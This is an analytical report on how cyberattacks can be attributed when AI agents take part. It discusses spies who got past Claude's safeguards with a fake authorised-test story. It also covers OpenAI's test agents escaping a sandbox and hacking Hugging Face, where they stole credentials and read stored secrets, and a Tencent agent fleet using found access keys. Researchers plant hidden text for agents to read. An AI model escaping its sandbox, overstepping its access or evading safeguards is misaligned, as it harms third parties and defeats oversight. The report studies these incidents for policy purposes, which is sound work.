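China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond to Reuters. When asked in January about a Taiwanese report on Chinese hacking, its spokesman accused the island's government of fabricating rumours, according to Taiwan Security Monitor's *Taiwan Affairs Office*. The office also alleged that Taiwan's military intelligence agencies were hacking the mainland.

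### The model provider as a witness

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can see what users type, what the model does in response and which account they use, while the victim of an attack sees only what reaches its network. Anthropic could read the hackers' cover story and watch them approve the next step. Investigators of older attacks usually needed an intercepted message or an informant to learn that much.

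The provider also has incomplete information. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that the evidence linking an agent's actions to its operator is split between the victim, who knows what the agent did, and the provider, who knows whose account it ran on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) observes that a developer may also see a model being misused without seeing the harm, which happens on somebody else's systems.

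Account records are also more useful for identifying a user than a state. Hackers can register under a false name, borrow someone else's account or connect through hijacked routers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so even users there with harmless purposes have to disguise their location. A real name would still not show who employed the user or who gave the order.

Beijing also has reasons to regard an American provider as partisan. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in March, responded to reports that the Pentagon was talking with leading AI companies about automated scouting of China's power grids. In September American agencies accused Chinese AI developers of copying the abilities of American models, including Claude, and Beijing called this a smear, according to La Nación's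 *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). Anthropic is therefore a witness against Chinese hackers and also an alleged victim of its Chinese competitors.

Anthropic's commercial motives are mixed. The consultant quoted in The Stack dismissed its report as "90% Flex 10% Value", meaning it was mostly an advertisement for what Claude can do. But Anthropic also had to admit that spies had got past its safeguards and used its product to steal from other companies, which would be an odd thing for a company to make up about itself. This admission makes the intrusions easier to believe. It gives much less support to the link to China, which Anthropic could have got wrong or overstated without further embarrassment.

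Such reports have since become routine. In September 2026 Anthropic published another on misuse of its models, covering more than 30 labelled groups. If other companies and victims can confirm some of these findings, outsiders will have a track record for judging the findings they cannot check.

### Kang Lee on Chinese and downloadable models

Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, expects investigators to lose AI developers as a source of evidence. In *Dark models*, Lee (2026) argues that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the companies behind the Chinese models do not report criminal misuse. Hackers also like these models because they are cheap and have weaker safeguards.

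Lee's main evidence comes from TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm. It found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after handing over scouting and malware development to the Chinese model DeepSeek and other open-source models. Lee thinks the important change is who can see the attacker.

His argument covers two situations. A Chinese company that runs a model on its own servers may have the same kinds of records as Anthropic, even if it never publishes them. But when hackers download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has no record of what they do with it.

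| Where the model runs | Who can see the prompts | Main obstacle to using them as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An American company's servers | The company | Beijing may regard the company as partisan |
| A Chinese company's servers | The company | It does not report misuse, and Washington may distrust what it releases |
| The hackers' own computers | The hackers | Investigators have to find or seize the files |

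If the records are in China, its government is better placed than anyone to check an accusation. It could ask the company for the records and publish them if they cleared the accused. Washington might suspect that they were forged, just as Beijing might suspect that Anthropic's records were.

Downloadable models have also become good enough for serious hacking. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026 that its developer planned to make downloadable. The paper concludes that the ability to break into a weakly defended company network autonomously is no longer limited to a few closed models. Downloadable models still trail closed ones on hacking tasks, but the gap is narrowing, so spies lose less capability by avoiding a provider that keeps records.

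Attackers may still leave a trail if they need to rent computers to run an AI model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, and needs far more computing power than an office computer has. A company renting out the hardware would have billing records, though it would not normally read the prompts.

The Taiwan attack may not be an example of Lee's problem. Hermes and OpenClaw are free to download, but an operator can connect them to a model on a company's servers. The attackers pretended to be running an authorised test, but this shows only that the model had some safeguards, which many downloadable models also have. An AI company may still have a full record of the attack, but Dream could not identify the model, so it does not know which company to ask.

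### Copying another group's habits

AI could also weaken an older kind of evidence, the habits by which analysts often recognise a hacking group, such as how it moves through a network or which passwords it steals first. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model could imitate these habits. Using a public catalogue of each group's methods, they instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to act as one of five known groups: two belonging to Russia's GRU, one to its SVR, a Chinese group and North Korea's Lazarus Group. The agents then attacked two simulated networks, defended by other AI agents, in 20 trials.

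The agents all began by scanning the network and guessing passwords, whichever group they were imitating. On the better-protected network they rarely got further, so there was little to distinguish one imitation from another. On the weaker network they broke in every time, and their later behaviour differed more. The share of their techniques that appeared in the real group's public profile ranged from 55% for Lazarus to 80% for the SVR's group. Balassone and colleagues conclude that individuals can now pass for state hackers, which "fundamentally" undermines attribution based on attackers' habits.

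The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers compared lists of techniques and did not test whether the imitation would fool an experienced analyst. The groups' profiles also overlap, so a high match with one does not rule out another. On the weaker network, the agents did not write custom malware, encrypt their communications with control servers or cover their tracks as the real groups do. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security tools.

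The result matters most for groups like Volt Typhoon that use little custom malware, because much of what a victim can observe is their habits. Imitating North Korean malware, as the GRU allegedly did, takes more work than writing a prompt based on public web pages, which was all Balassone and colleagues needed.

AI can also help a group hide its own habits. According to Uren, the security company Bitdefender linked SilkParasite, a group spying on governments in Central Asia, to China with medium confidence. The group had seven remote-control programs in several programming languages, with signs that AI had helped write them. Uren expects it to become much harder to tell that such different tools belong to one group.

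Bitdefender nevertheless connected all seven programs. Two of them shared an overall design despite being written in different languages, and Bitdefender suspected that the hackers had given an AI model the same specification twice, though it acknowledged that the evidence was not conclusive. The programs also contained leftover test functions and placeholder encryption keys that a careful programmer would have removed.

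### What attackers still leave behind

Lee's own evidence gives good reason to doubt that downloadable models will make hackers anonymous, since TeamT5 could still tell that the groups using DeepSeek were affiliated with the Chinese state. Lee also contrasts AI agents with QTFY, whose members built their own scanning system. But the FBI traced QTFY through leased servers, email accounts and payments, and AI agents also need servers that someone has to pay for.

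The same kind of evidence helped in Mexico, where a hacker group used an AI agent to break into six government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. Trend Micro, a security company, was tracking the group under a name the company had assigned. When another report on the attacks included indicators of compromise, Trend Micro could confirm that the report described the same group, but the match did not establish who the hackers were.

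Investigators can also obtain prompt records without the provider's help. Trend Micro's account drew on leaked conversations with the agent, and Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* (2026) mentions other attackers who left behind prompt logs and agent settings. Such mistakes may reveal more when attackers use agents, because agents keep more thorough records than human hackers usually do. Claude kept organised notes on every stage of the GTG-1002 intrusions so that one operator could take over from another, and Dream found an entire workspace.

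Downloadable models therefore deprive investigators of evidence from AI providers, which has been available only since hackers began using hosted AI. Investigators can still use the evidence they relied on before, such as servers, payments and the choice of targets. Lee's concern is still justified, because a disciplined intelligence service will leak fewer files than the attackers in Taiwan did, and rebuilding tools after exposure now takes less work. Investigators may also have to decide whether a file they recover is a careless operator's real log or a fake generated with AI for them to find.

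## AI agents that broke into systems without orders

People chose the targets when AI agents attacked Taiwan's government and the organisations in Anthropic's report. In July 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack when their agents escaped from the test environment. Without orders, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The two companies needed a week after the intrusion ended to work out whose agents were responsible.

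That autumn, outside researchers traced another group of misbehaving agents to the Chinese company Tencent, which admitted part of what they alleged. Neither case became a serious dispute, largely because of conditions that would be missing in a crisis between states.

### An attacker nobody could name

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
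|---|---|
| 8 July | Agents in an OpenAI hacking test reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by AI agents of unknown origin and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents misbehaving in its own systems |
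| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that the incidents are probably connected |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly names its own models |

Hugging Face had plenty of evidence about what the intruder did, including more than 17,000 logged events, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Using AI agents to analyze the events, it had within hours a timeline, a list of the login details the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoys. It concluded that an "autonomous AI agent system" had run the whole attack.

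The company first tried this analysis with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked it because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and that model helped reveal an American company's accident.

Hugging Face could not tell from the logs which model the agents ran on or who was running them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never released and was testing with some safeguards turned off. Hugging Face had wrongly guessed that someone had either tricked a hosted model into ignoring its safeguards or used a downloadable model that had none. With either guess, it was also assuming that a person had aimed the agents at the company.

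Two details look like clues in hindsight, though neither would have ruled out a deliberate attack. Hugging Face noticed that the agents seemed to run on software built for security research. Its co-founder Thomas Wolf later said that the intruder had browsed cybersecurity datasets rather than anything a human attacker could sell, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware. The agents were hunting for the answers to a hacking test, which fits that behavior. But the spies who misused Claude also relied on ordinary security-testing tools, and an intelligence service might well want datasets about hacking.

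Hugging Face's investigation also turned up a more direct lead, the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Even an investigator who spotted this at once could not have safely blamed OpenAI, because the attacker might have hacked OpenAI too and used its server as a relay. In Lin's invented case, the trail led to 84-year-old Karen's computer because the attacker had hacked it and used it as a relay.

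During those five days, commentators mostly thought about human attackers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* called the attack one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack, and warned that "nation-state hackers and cybercriminals" were developing similar tools. It did not raise the possibility of an accident, though it noted that Hugging Face had not attributed the attack. Focusing on human attackers was reasonable in July, because someone had directed the AI in the best-known earlier case, which Anthropic had reported.

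### The developer did not know either

According to its report, OpenAI was worried that it might be a victim when it called Hugging Face on 17 July. If a government had asked OpenAI that day whether its models were responsible, an honest executive would have answered that there was no sign of it, and that denial would have been false.

OpenAI had seen warning signs. On 27 June a security alert led its staff to a hacking test in which agents were misusing an internal server to pass messages to one another. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' activity caused the server to fail on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline the next day. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals.

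The discovery owed a good deal to luck. The alert on 19 July went off because agents had also been attacking OpenAI's own systems. While cleaning up, OpenAI's staff checked an outside storage account where the agents had been keeping files and found login details for Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to investigate.

Three matches then linked the two investigations. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the login credentials OpenAI had found, because an intruder in its own systems had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Such credentials are usually long random strings, so two companies are very unlikely to find the same stolen ones by coincidence.

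The matches showed that both companies were dealing with the same intruder, but it could have been an outsider who had hacked OpenAI first rather than OpenAI's own agents. OpenAI settled this with its test records, which it used to identify which model was behind particular steps and on what day. No outside investigator could have learned this from the victim's logs. On 10 July, for example, one agent found login details for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents.

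### How much a confession proves

OpenAI disclosed the breach a day after linking it to its models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

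The first admission left out many details. The Record noted that the two companies gave materially different accounts of how the agents had got in, and that OpenAI had not said what data the agents had reached. According to Fortune (2026), AI executives were calling for more details three days later, and neither company had given the exact date of the attack. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions about it. The technical report, which allows for both companies' versions of the break-in, came out about five weeks after the admission.

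Those gaps did little harm because Hugging Face was not looking for reasons to disbelieve OpenAI, whereas a hostile government would have been. Differing accounts of a break-in are normal in the first days of an investigation, but accounts would also differ if the parties were still agreeing on a cover story.

A confession like OpenAI's is strong evidence of who was responsible. A company has little to gain from falsely admitting that it hacked a business partner, and it would risk lawsuits, regulatory action and perhaps a police investigation. The confession is much weaker evidence that nobody ordered the attack, because a company that had ordered it would also have called it an accident.

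OpenAI's report offers some support for the second claim. The agents went after material related to their test, and they also did serious damage inside OpenAI, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company planning to steal from another would be unlikely to expose its own secrets. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its key findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, to assess how the models had behaved.

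A government that distrusted the United States could still object that all three reviewers are American and that OpenAI controlled the records they needed. The 956 secrets included login details for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent that read those details did not necessarily use them to alter a log, but anyone asked to rely on OpenAI's logs would want to know that none had.

### Zoo entrances and Tencent Cloud

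In the Tencent case, the Swarmchasers, a small group of independent researchers, identified the source before the company said anything. They were watching urlquery.net, a public service that opens web pages on request, scans them for threats and publishes a record of each visit. AI agents had learned to use the service to reach pages they could not open themselves. According to Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the same kind of monitoring had earlier exposed long-running activity by OpenAI's agents.

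A new set of agents appeared in the records from 28 September 2026, making requests about Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. Their questions included which entrance of a zoo most Amap users navigate to. On 4 October alone they made 1,810 requests about 213 places, according to *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), published that day. Up to 14 agents worked at once. The researchers called them a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no sign that the agents were communicating.

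The case for Tencent rested on several kinds of evidence:

- The agents sent their results to temporary online inboxes. Of the 15 inboxes for Amap data that the researchers could read, 14 had been set up from addresses belonging to Tencent Cloud, the company's computer-rental business.
- The agents' traffic passed through a server called "hysandbox-ats". Tencent uses "Hy" as a short name for Hunyuan, its family of AI models, and a sandbox is a sealed-off environment for running programs.
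- Late in the evening by universal time, the agents' labels already carried the next day's date, as they would in China.

The cloud addresses are good evidence of where the agents ran but weaker evidence of who ran them, because Tencent rents its computers to other companies. The server name makes an ordinary customer less likely, since one would have little reason to choose it. A forger could have chosen it, though, and the dates fit Singapore and Taiwan as well as they fit China. Forgery still seems unlikely, because the questions were about zoo entrances and someone trying to frame Tencent would probably have picked a more alarming subject.

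In 211 of the records, the agents also labelled themselves "claude", after Anthropic's model. Perez and colleagues rejected this label because the agents' code looked like that of Tencent's Hy4 or Zhipu's GLM, both Chinese models. They were probably right, as models often misidentify themselves. But an official who wanted to blame an American company could have misled people by quoting those labels accurately.

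### Questioning the suspects

The Swarmchasers then put questions to the intruders, which investigators of older attacks could not do. They had noticed a message suggesting that the agents had found their preliminary report, so they added text to it that agents could read but people could not see. The text advertised a service that fetched web data for agents, which the researchers ran with a Claude agent. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, believe this was the first time that outsiders had communicated with such a fleet while it was running.

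One agent did not name its model when asked on 7 October. It described itself as an automated research agent and said its operator was checking a fact about a map. When the researchers asked about its surroundings, it said it was running in a restricted cloud environment, which it called "Tencent hysandbox". It declined to give more detail, citing security reasons.

This apparent confession is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent may have been repeating what it had just read about itself. The preliminary report had named both Tencent and the "hysandbox-ats" server on the same page where the researchers advertised their service. The agent's fleet also sometimes called itself Claude, so its agents' claims about their own identity are unreliable. The answer would have been strong evidence only if it had revealed something true about Tencent's systems that the researchers had not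 already published.

Publishing an investigation early also lets outsiders tamper with the evidence while it is still coming in. On 5 October, somebody unconnected with the research posted a note in one of the fleet's inboxes, citing the report and telling the operator to move to new infrastructure. The agents stopped within the hour and came back about eight hours later. Perez and colleagues concluded from the timing that the fleet later opened new inboxes because the old one was full, not because of the note.

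### What Tencent admitted

Tencent responded on 16 October, two days after the full report. It said agents it was using to evaluate other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways, according to *China's Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Its Hunyuan unit denied that the activity came from Hunyuan models and said a review had found no deliberate targeting or coordination. The company promised tighter network controls and closer monitoring. Reuters thought this was the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged such an incident.

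In effect, Tencent accepted that it was the operator but denied being the developer. Its account is compatible with the researchers' evidence, which strongly indicated where the agents ran but could not establish which model they used. If Tencent was testing GLM, for instance, both sides would be right. Tencent did not name the models in the statement that Reuters reported, so outsiders cannot check, and it is not clear whether another developer bears any responsibility.

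The denial of deliberate targeting is harder to assess. Somebody presumably wrote questions that only Amap's data could answer, so the agents did not go to Amap by accident. But Tencent may not have intended what they did once Amap blocked them, when they tried other websites as go-betweens and used access keys they had found in published code. Tencent also competes with Alibaba in AI, which could suggest a motive, though a company would be unlikely to steal statistics about zoo gates from a rival.

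The researchers recorded 2,818 attempts, most of which failed, and found no evidence that the agents had got past Amap's main defences. Because the damage was so small and the victim, Alibaba, declined to comment, Tencent risked little by making a partial admission.

### Cases that came out late

Within weeks of OpenAI's admission, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. This is encouraging because it suggests that one company's admission makes the next one easier. The disclosures also mean that such accidents were more common than anyone outside the labs knew in July, when commentators were discussing criminals and spies.

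Other cases took longer to emerge. Eicher and colleagues cite a Reuters report of 4 September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website. This was the first disclosure of the hijacking, and it came more than six weeks after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders therefore cannot treat a developer's silence as evidence that its agents were not involved.

Independent tracing makes up for some of this. In *The Great Escape*, an analysis for the security group Cisco Talos, Fetterman (2026) considers the OpenAI-linked activity of 2026 fully traceable through public records. Sizov notes that much of it was easy to spot because the agents kept using the same methods and hardly tried to hide. Volt Typhoon's hackers, by contrast, took great care to avoid leaving a trail.

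Treating this carelessness as a sign of an accident could work for a while, but an intelligence service can be careless on purpose. If governments come to forgive attacks that look like a test gone wrong, a service that wants to get into a rival's power grid has a reason to use noisy agents, public websites and software built for security research.

### The same accident between rival states

The companies settled these cases without outside help because the developer or operator admitted responsibility, the damage was small and the victim was not a rival state. In a crisis between the United States and China, all three conditions could be absent.

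OpenAI made its own decision to confess, and did so within about a day of linking its agents to the break-in. If the agents had shut down a Chinese water system, the White House would want a say in what the company admitted and when. Officials might fear that Beijing would treat an American company's admission as the American government's. A military laboratory could not confess on its own. If the agents ran on a downloaded model, the model's developer would have no records of what they did.

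A prompt confession would persuade a rival government less than it persuaded Hugging Face. Suppose a government thinks an accident and an ordered attack are equally likely. It expects its rival to admit a real accident 90% of the time, and to pass off an ordered attack as an accident 60% of the time. If the rival says it was an accident, the government should be only 60% sure that it was. Hugging Face started with almost no reason to think that OpenAI would attack it on purpose.

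Beijing would have reasons to doubt an American explanation that AI agents had entered a Chinese power grid without orders during a test, including earlier reports of Pentagon interest in using AI to scout those grids. Washington would be just as doubtful of a similar explanation from a Chinese company, given what it believes about Volt Typhoon.

Hugging Face could hold off naming a culprit because the damage was limited. It lost some internal data and login details but found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. The agents could have done worse, since they had gained full control of at least one of its servers. A government with a hospital or a power station out of action would be under pressure to name somebody within hours. In July it took a week to identify the correct culprit, and the obvious suspects during that week were all people.

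The exchange on 20 July would be the hardest part to repeat between an American company and a Chinese utility. OpenAI told Hugging Face which stolen login details it had found, and Hugging Face told OpenAI which ones it had already replaced and what else it had found in its logs. They could do this because they were business partners. A Chinese utility that answered the same questions would be telling its suspected attacker what it had noticed and, by omission, what it had missed. The American company would be showing a rival how its most advanced unreleased model behaves. Tencent and Alibaba are competitors, but they answer to the same government, which could have made them compare records.

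A rival could also accept that the agents acted without orders and still demand compensation. OpenAI's staff knew by the end of June that agents were misbehaving in a hacking test, and they let the test continue. Healey's scale of state responsibility includes governments that merely ignore attacks from their territory, and Beijing could argue that it should also include governments that let their companies run such tests without adequate controls.

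## The RAND exercise: officials facing an attack by an unknown culprit

In spring 2025 the American research organisation RAND began asking small groups of officials and analysts to advise a fictional president after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The attacker might have been China, terrorists or AI agents acting without orders. The advice differed sharply depending on the suspect. Participants wanted to prevent China's next move, for example against Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted its help if AI agents were.

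### What participants learned, and when

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of this exercise, called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months. Each run took about two hours. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

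In the first turn, set in late 2025 or early 2026, an expert briefed participants on a huge cyberattack that had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the equipment that controls water and power. A fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. Participants could question the expert, but they got no information about who was responsible. In the scenario, the government was considering military options against the suspected states and a shutdown of digital systems to contain AI agents.

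The second turn was set a week later. Participants now heard that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

Participants received this news as confirmed fact, so they did not have to do the hardest part of a real investigation, which is to establish that no government had given the agents their orders and then convince Beijing. Just identifying the agents at Hugging Face took about a week, even with the developer's help.

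Fifty people took part in the four runs. Seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials. Nine of the 12 participants in the third group were junior analysts.

### A different response for each culprit

| Suspected culprit | Response participants favoured | China's role |
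|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| AI agents without orders | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

Participants considered these responses mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing to work closely with it to contain the agents.

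A wrong guess could therefore do more harm than a delay. If Washington mobilised against China over something AI agents had done, it would lose the partner it needed and might start a war, while the agents kept spreading. If it mistook a Chinese attack for an accident, it might tell the attacker which American networks were damaged. Threats might also fail to deter the agents. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive threats and weigh costs, and that a powerful AI outside human control may not respond to threats.

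Participants identified what they called "no-regret" responses, steps worth taking whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. In every run, though, they doubted that the government could carry out a large-scale shutdown. These steps also did not settle what the president should tell Beijing.

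### China before the culprit was known

Smith and colleagues do not report any group deciding to ask China for help, warn it or retaliate before knowing who was responsible. Most of the preferences they record are conditional. If China was guilty, participants favoured an "assertive response", which they said was meant to stop further Chinese action, not to punish China.

Participants worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. A warning was the option that depended least on knowing who had attacked, because China might see an opportunity even if it was innocent. But a warning could make it harder to ask China for help later. If American ships moved towards Taiwan as a precaution, Beijing would have trouble telling whether Washington was being careful or had already decided that China was to blame.

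The request for help came mainly in the second turn, after participants learned about the AI agents. All four groups then considered international cooperation vital, including with China. They wished the two governments had already set up a back channel for discussing rogue AI, so that officials would not have to explain the idea to each other for the first time during a crisis.

Participants leaned towards more aggressive responses because they could not tell whether more attacks were coming. They also leaned towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. The report does not say how much of this aggression they would have directed at China. Some of it may have meant shutting down American systems.

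### Why a third suspect makes the choice harder

If the only suspects are China and runaway AI agents, any clue that makes China less likely makes the agents more likely, and so strengthens the case for seeking China's help. This no longer follows if there is a third suspect, because the clue may point to that suspect instead of the agents.

Suppose officials also suspect Russia, and investigators then find code resembling an old Russian hacking tool. They think they would find such code 40% of the time if Russia was responsible and, because others can copy the tool, 10% of the time if it was not. These numbers are invented.

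| Suspect | Chance of guilt before | Chance of finding the clue if guilty | Chance of guilt after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 50% | 10% | 31% |
| Russia | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| AI agents without orders | 30% | 10% | 19% |

The clue makes both China and the AI agents less likely to be the culprit, but China remains more likely than the agents by the same ratio, 5 to 3. An official who argued from the clue that Washington should now ask Beijing to help contain the agents would be drawing the wrong conclusion.

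The leading suspect is also only 50% likely to be guilty, and Americans in the experiment by Jardine and colleagues wanted to be 60% certain before retaliating.

RAND's participants wanted China's help against terrorists as well as against AI agents, so a clue that shifted suspicion from China to terrorists would still favour cooperation. The kind of cooperation would differ, because governments can build a coalition against terrorists over weeks, whereas they would need to lock down networks quickly to stop AI agents from spreading.

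Signs that AI agents did the hacking would not establish whether anyone ordered the attack, because a Chinese intelligence service or terrorists could also have used agents. To support the explanation that nobody ordered it, investigators would need evidence that would be unlikely if somebody had.

Participants wanted a reliable way to trace the agents' origin or owner, and a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. These are separate tasks, because the agents could come from a Chinese laboratory even if no one in Beijing had ordered the attack. Washington would then be asking for help from the country whose laboratory had lost control of them. The published scenario does not say who built the agents, so participants did not have to consider that possibility.

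They also doubted that the government could do this analysis alone. Many noted that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies and that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks to learn what the agents were doing.

### How much four runs can show

RAND combined the results of the four runs and published no votes or tallies of suspects, so readers cannot tell whether the group of officials was quicker to suspect China than the group made up mostly of junior analysts. According to the report, participants in all four runs discussed who was responsible and suggested investing in faster attribution.

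The differences it does record are mostly about other matters. Two groups discussed how the public would react, and participants in both disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised ordinary telecommunications. Compromised lines would also affect a call to Beijing, since neither government could be sure who was on the other end.

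Four runs is a small number even for this series. Another *Infinite Potential* report, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten runs with 119 participants, though its scenario is about an AI-generated virus. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, so differences between groups might be due to those changes.

The bigger limitation is that everyone played an American official. The runs show what these participants would want from China, but not whether China would provide it or believe that the AI agents were real. RAND also mostly invited people who worked on or were interested in AI policy, and they may have been readier to consider a rogue AI than the people who would handle a real attack.

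The scenario's designers also chose to emphasise the loss of control over AI. People who learn of a deadly attack by an unknown culprit, and then discuss options that suit different culprits, will naturally want to know who did it. Their demand for better attribution is therefore weak evidence that attribution would be the government's most urgent need. The point that different culprits call for conflicting responses is more convincing, because readers can check the reasoning themselves.

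In future runs, RAND may give participants a way to attribute the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would give a better idea of how much quick attribution affects their decisions.

### Three exercises in Europe

In July 2026 RAND published findings from similar exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. These exercises offer little evidence about attribution, because participants knew from the scenario who the attackers were. Criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). The paper does not list attribution among the issues that dominated the discussions.

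The 15 to 20 officials in each session disagreed about other questions that would matter in a dispute with a rival. They debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They also argued about whether they were facing a national crisis at all.

The officials' government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so it could not act against the company without admitting its own failure. Officials also could not independently assess the model and had to rely on the developer's account of the risks. If such a model damaged another country's hospitals, the developer's government would have a motive to play down the company's role, and a rival would know that.

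In an exercise on AI-enabled cybercrime described by the Singapore research institute RSIS (2026), participants worked out who had the authority to decide what before they discussed tools or forensics, so attribution was not their first concern either. RSIS observed that the early stages of an incident often unfold before anyone is clear about the attacker's identity or intent.

### Exercises with Chinese participants

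There appears to be no public account of an exercise in which American and Chinese officials together faced a deadly cyberattack with several possible culprits. A former senior US official described the closest equivalent, which concerned a weapon, in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an article about unofficial talks between well-connected experts from the two countries.

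In that role-play, an algorithm went wrong and one fictional country's weapon hit another's plane, killing the pilot. Participants quickly recognised that in a tense situation neither side would believe the other's claim that it was an accident. The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss general principles, though this is an American's account of what Chinese participants thought. Participants expected disbelief even though their problem was simpler than RAND's, because everyone knew whose weapon it was and only the intent was in doubt.

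American and Chinese officials had also held two secret cyber war games in 2011, according to Army Technology. In the first, each side explained how it would respond to a sophisticated virus like Stuxnet, and in the second, how it would respond to an attack by the other side. Silicon UK quoted Jim Lewis, of the Washington think tank that helped to organise the games, as saying the first "went well, the second one not so well". Two games are very weak evidence, but this fits the idea that rivals find it easier to work together before one of them is the culprit.

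About 40 people from a dozen Asia-Pacific economies took part in a more recent exercise in Dalian, China, in August 2026. Its organisers, Luo and Miailhe (2026), write that the exercise examined whether participants knew whom to call when an AI-related disruption crossed borders. A government that knew whom to call might still not believe the person who answered.

In other exercises, the people playing China were not necessarily from China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise held in Washington in April 2025, in which some participants played American agencies and others played China. They faced ambiguous reports that an AI laboratory had lost control of a system, followed by signs of foreign interference.

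A 2018 game called Red Horizon had American, Chinese, Russian and NATO teams. The Davis Center's *Race Against the AI* describes how a software crash let an AI take over the American team's forces and begin launching nuclear weapons. One of the team's first thoughts was a Chinese cyberattack. They stopped the launch with about five seconds left and didn't tell the other teams until the final debriefing. The essay does not give the players' nationalities, so it can't be used to predict how Russian or Chinese officials would behave. It does show that it can be tempting to hide an accident from the rivals who most need to know about it.

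Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has called for joint or parallel US-Chinese exercises on AI risks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao (2026) later warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that governments might have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an intentional attack. Parallel exercises would be easier to arrange, because each country could run the same scenario at home. But in a joint exercise, Chinese officials could explain what evidence they would need before helping, so Americans would not have to guess.

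## Proposals for attribution that rival states could accept

The participants in RAND's exercise wanted to identify attackers faster, but even with a quick answer, the United States would still have had to convince Beijing. Since 2014, researchers and companies have proposed ways to make attribution believable to a rival. Some proposals would set up an international body to investigate attacks. Others would make accusers publish more of their evidence, or make AI agents easier to trace.

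### Who would sit on an attribution body

The plans for an international body differ mainly over the role of governments. In 2014 the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, proposed a council of states that would agree on a culprit, hear the accused state's defence and rule on damages. *From Articulation to Implementation* (Charney, English and colleagues, 2016), a Microsoft white paper, suggested a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. RAND researchers later proposed leaving governments out.

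| Plan | Members | Role of governments |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, 2014 | States | They decide who was responsible and settle the dispute |
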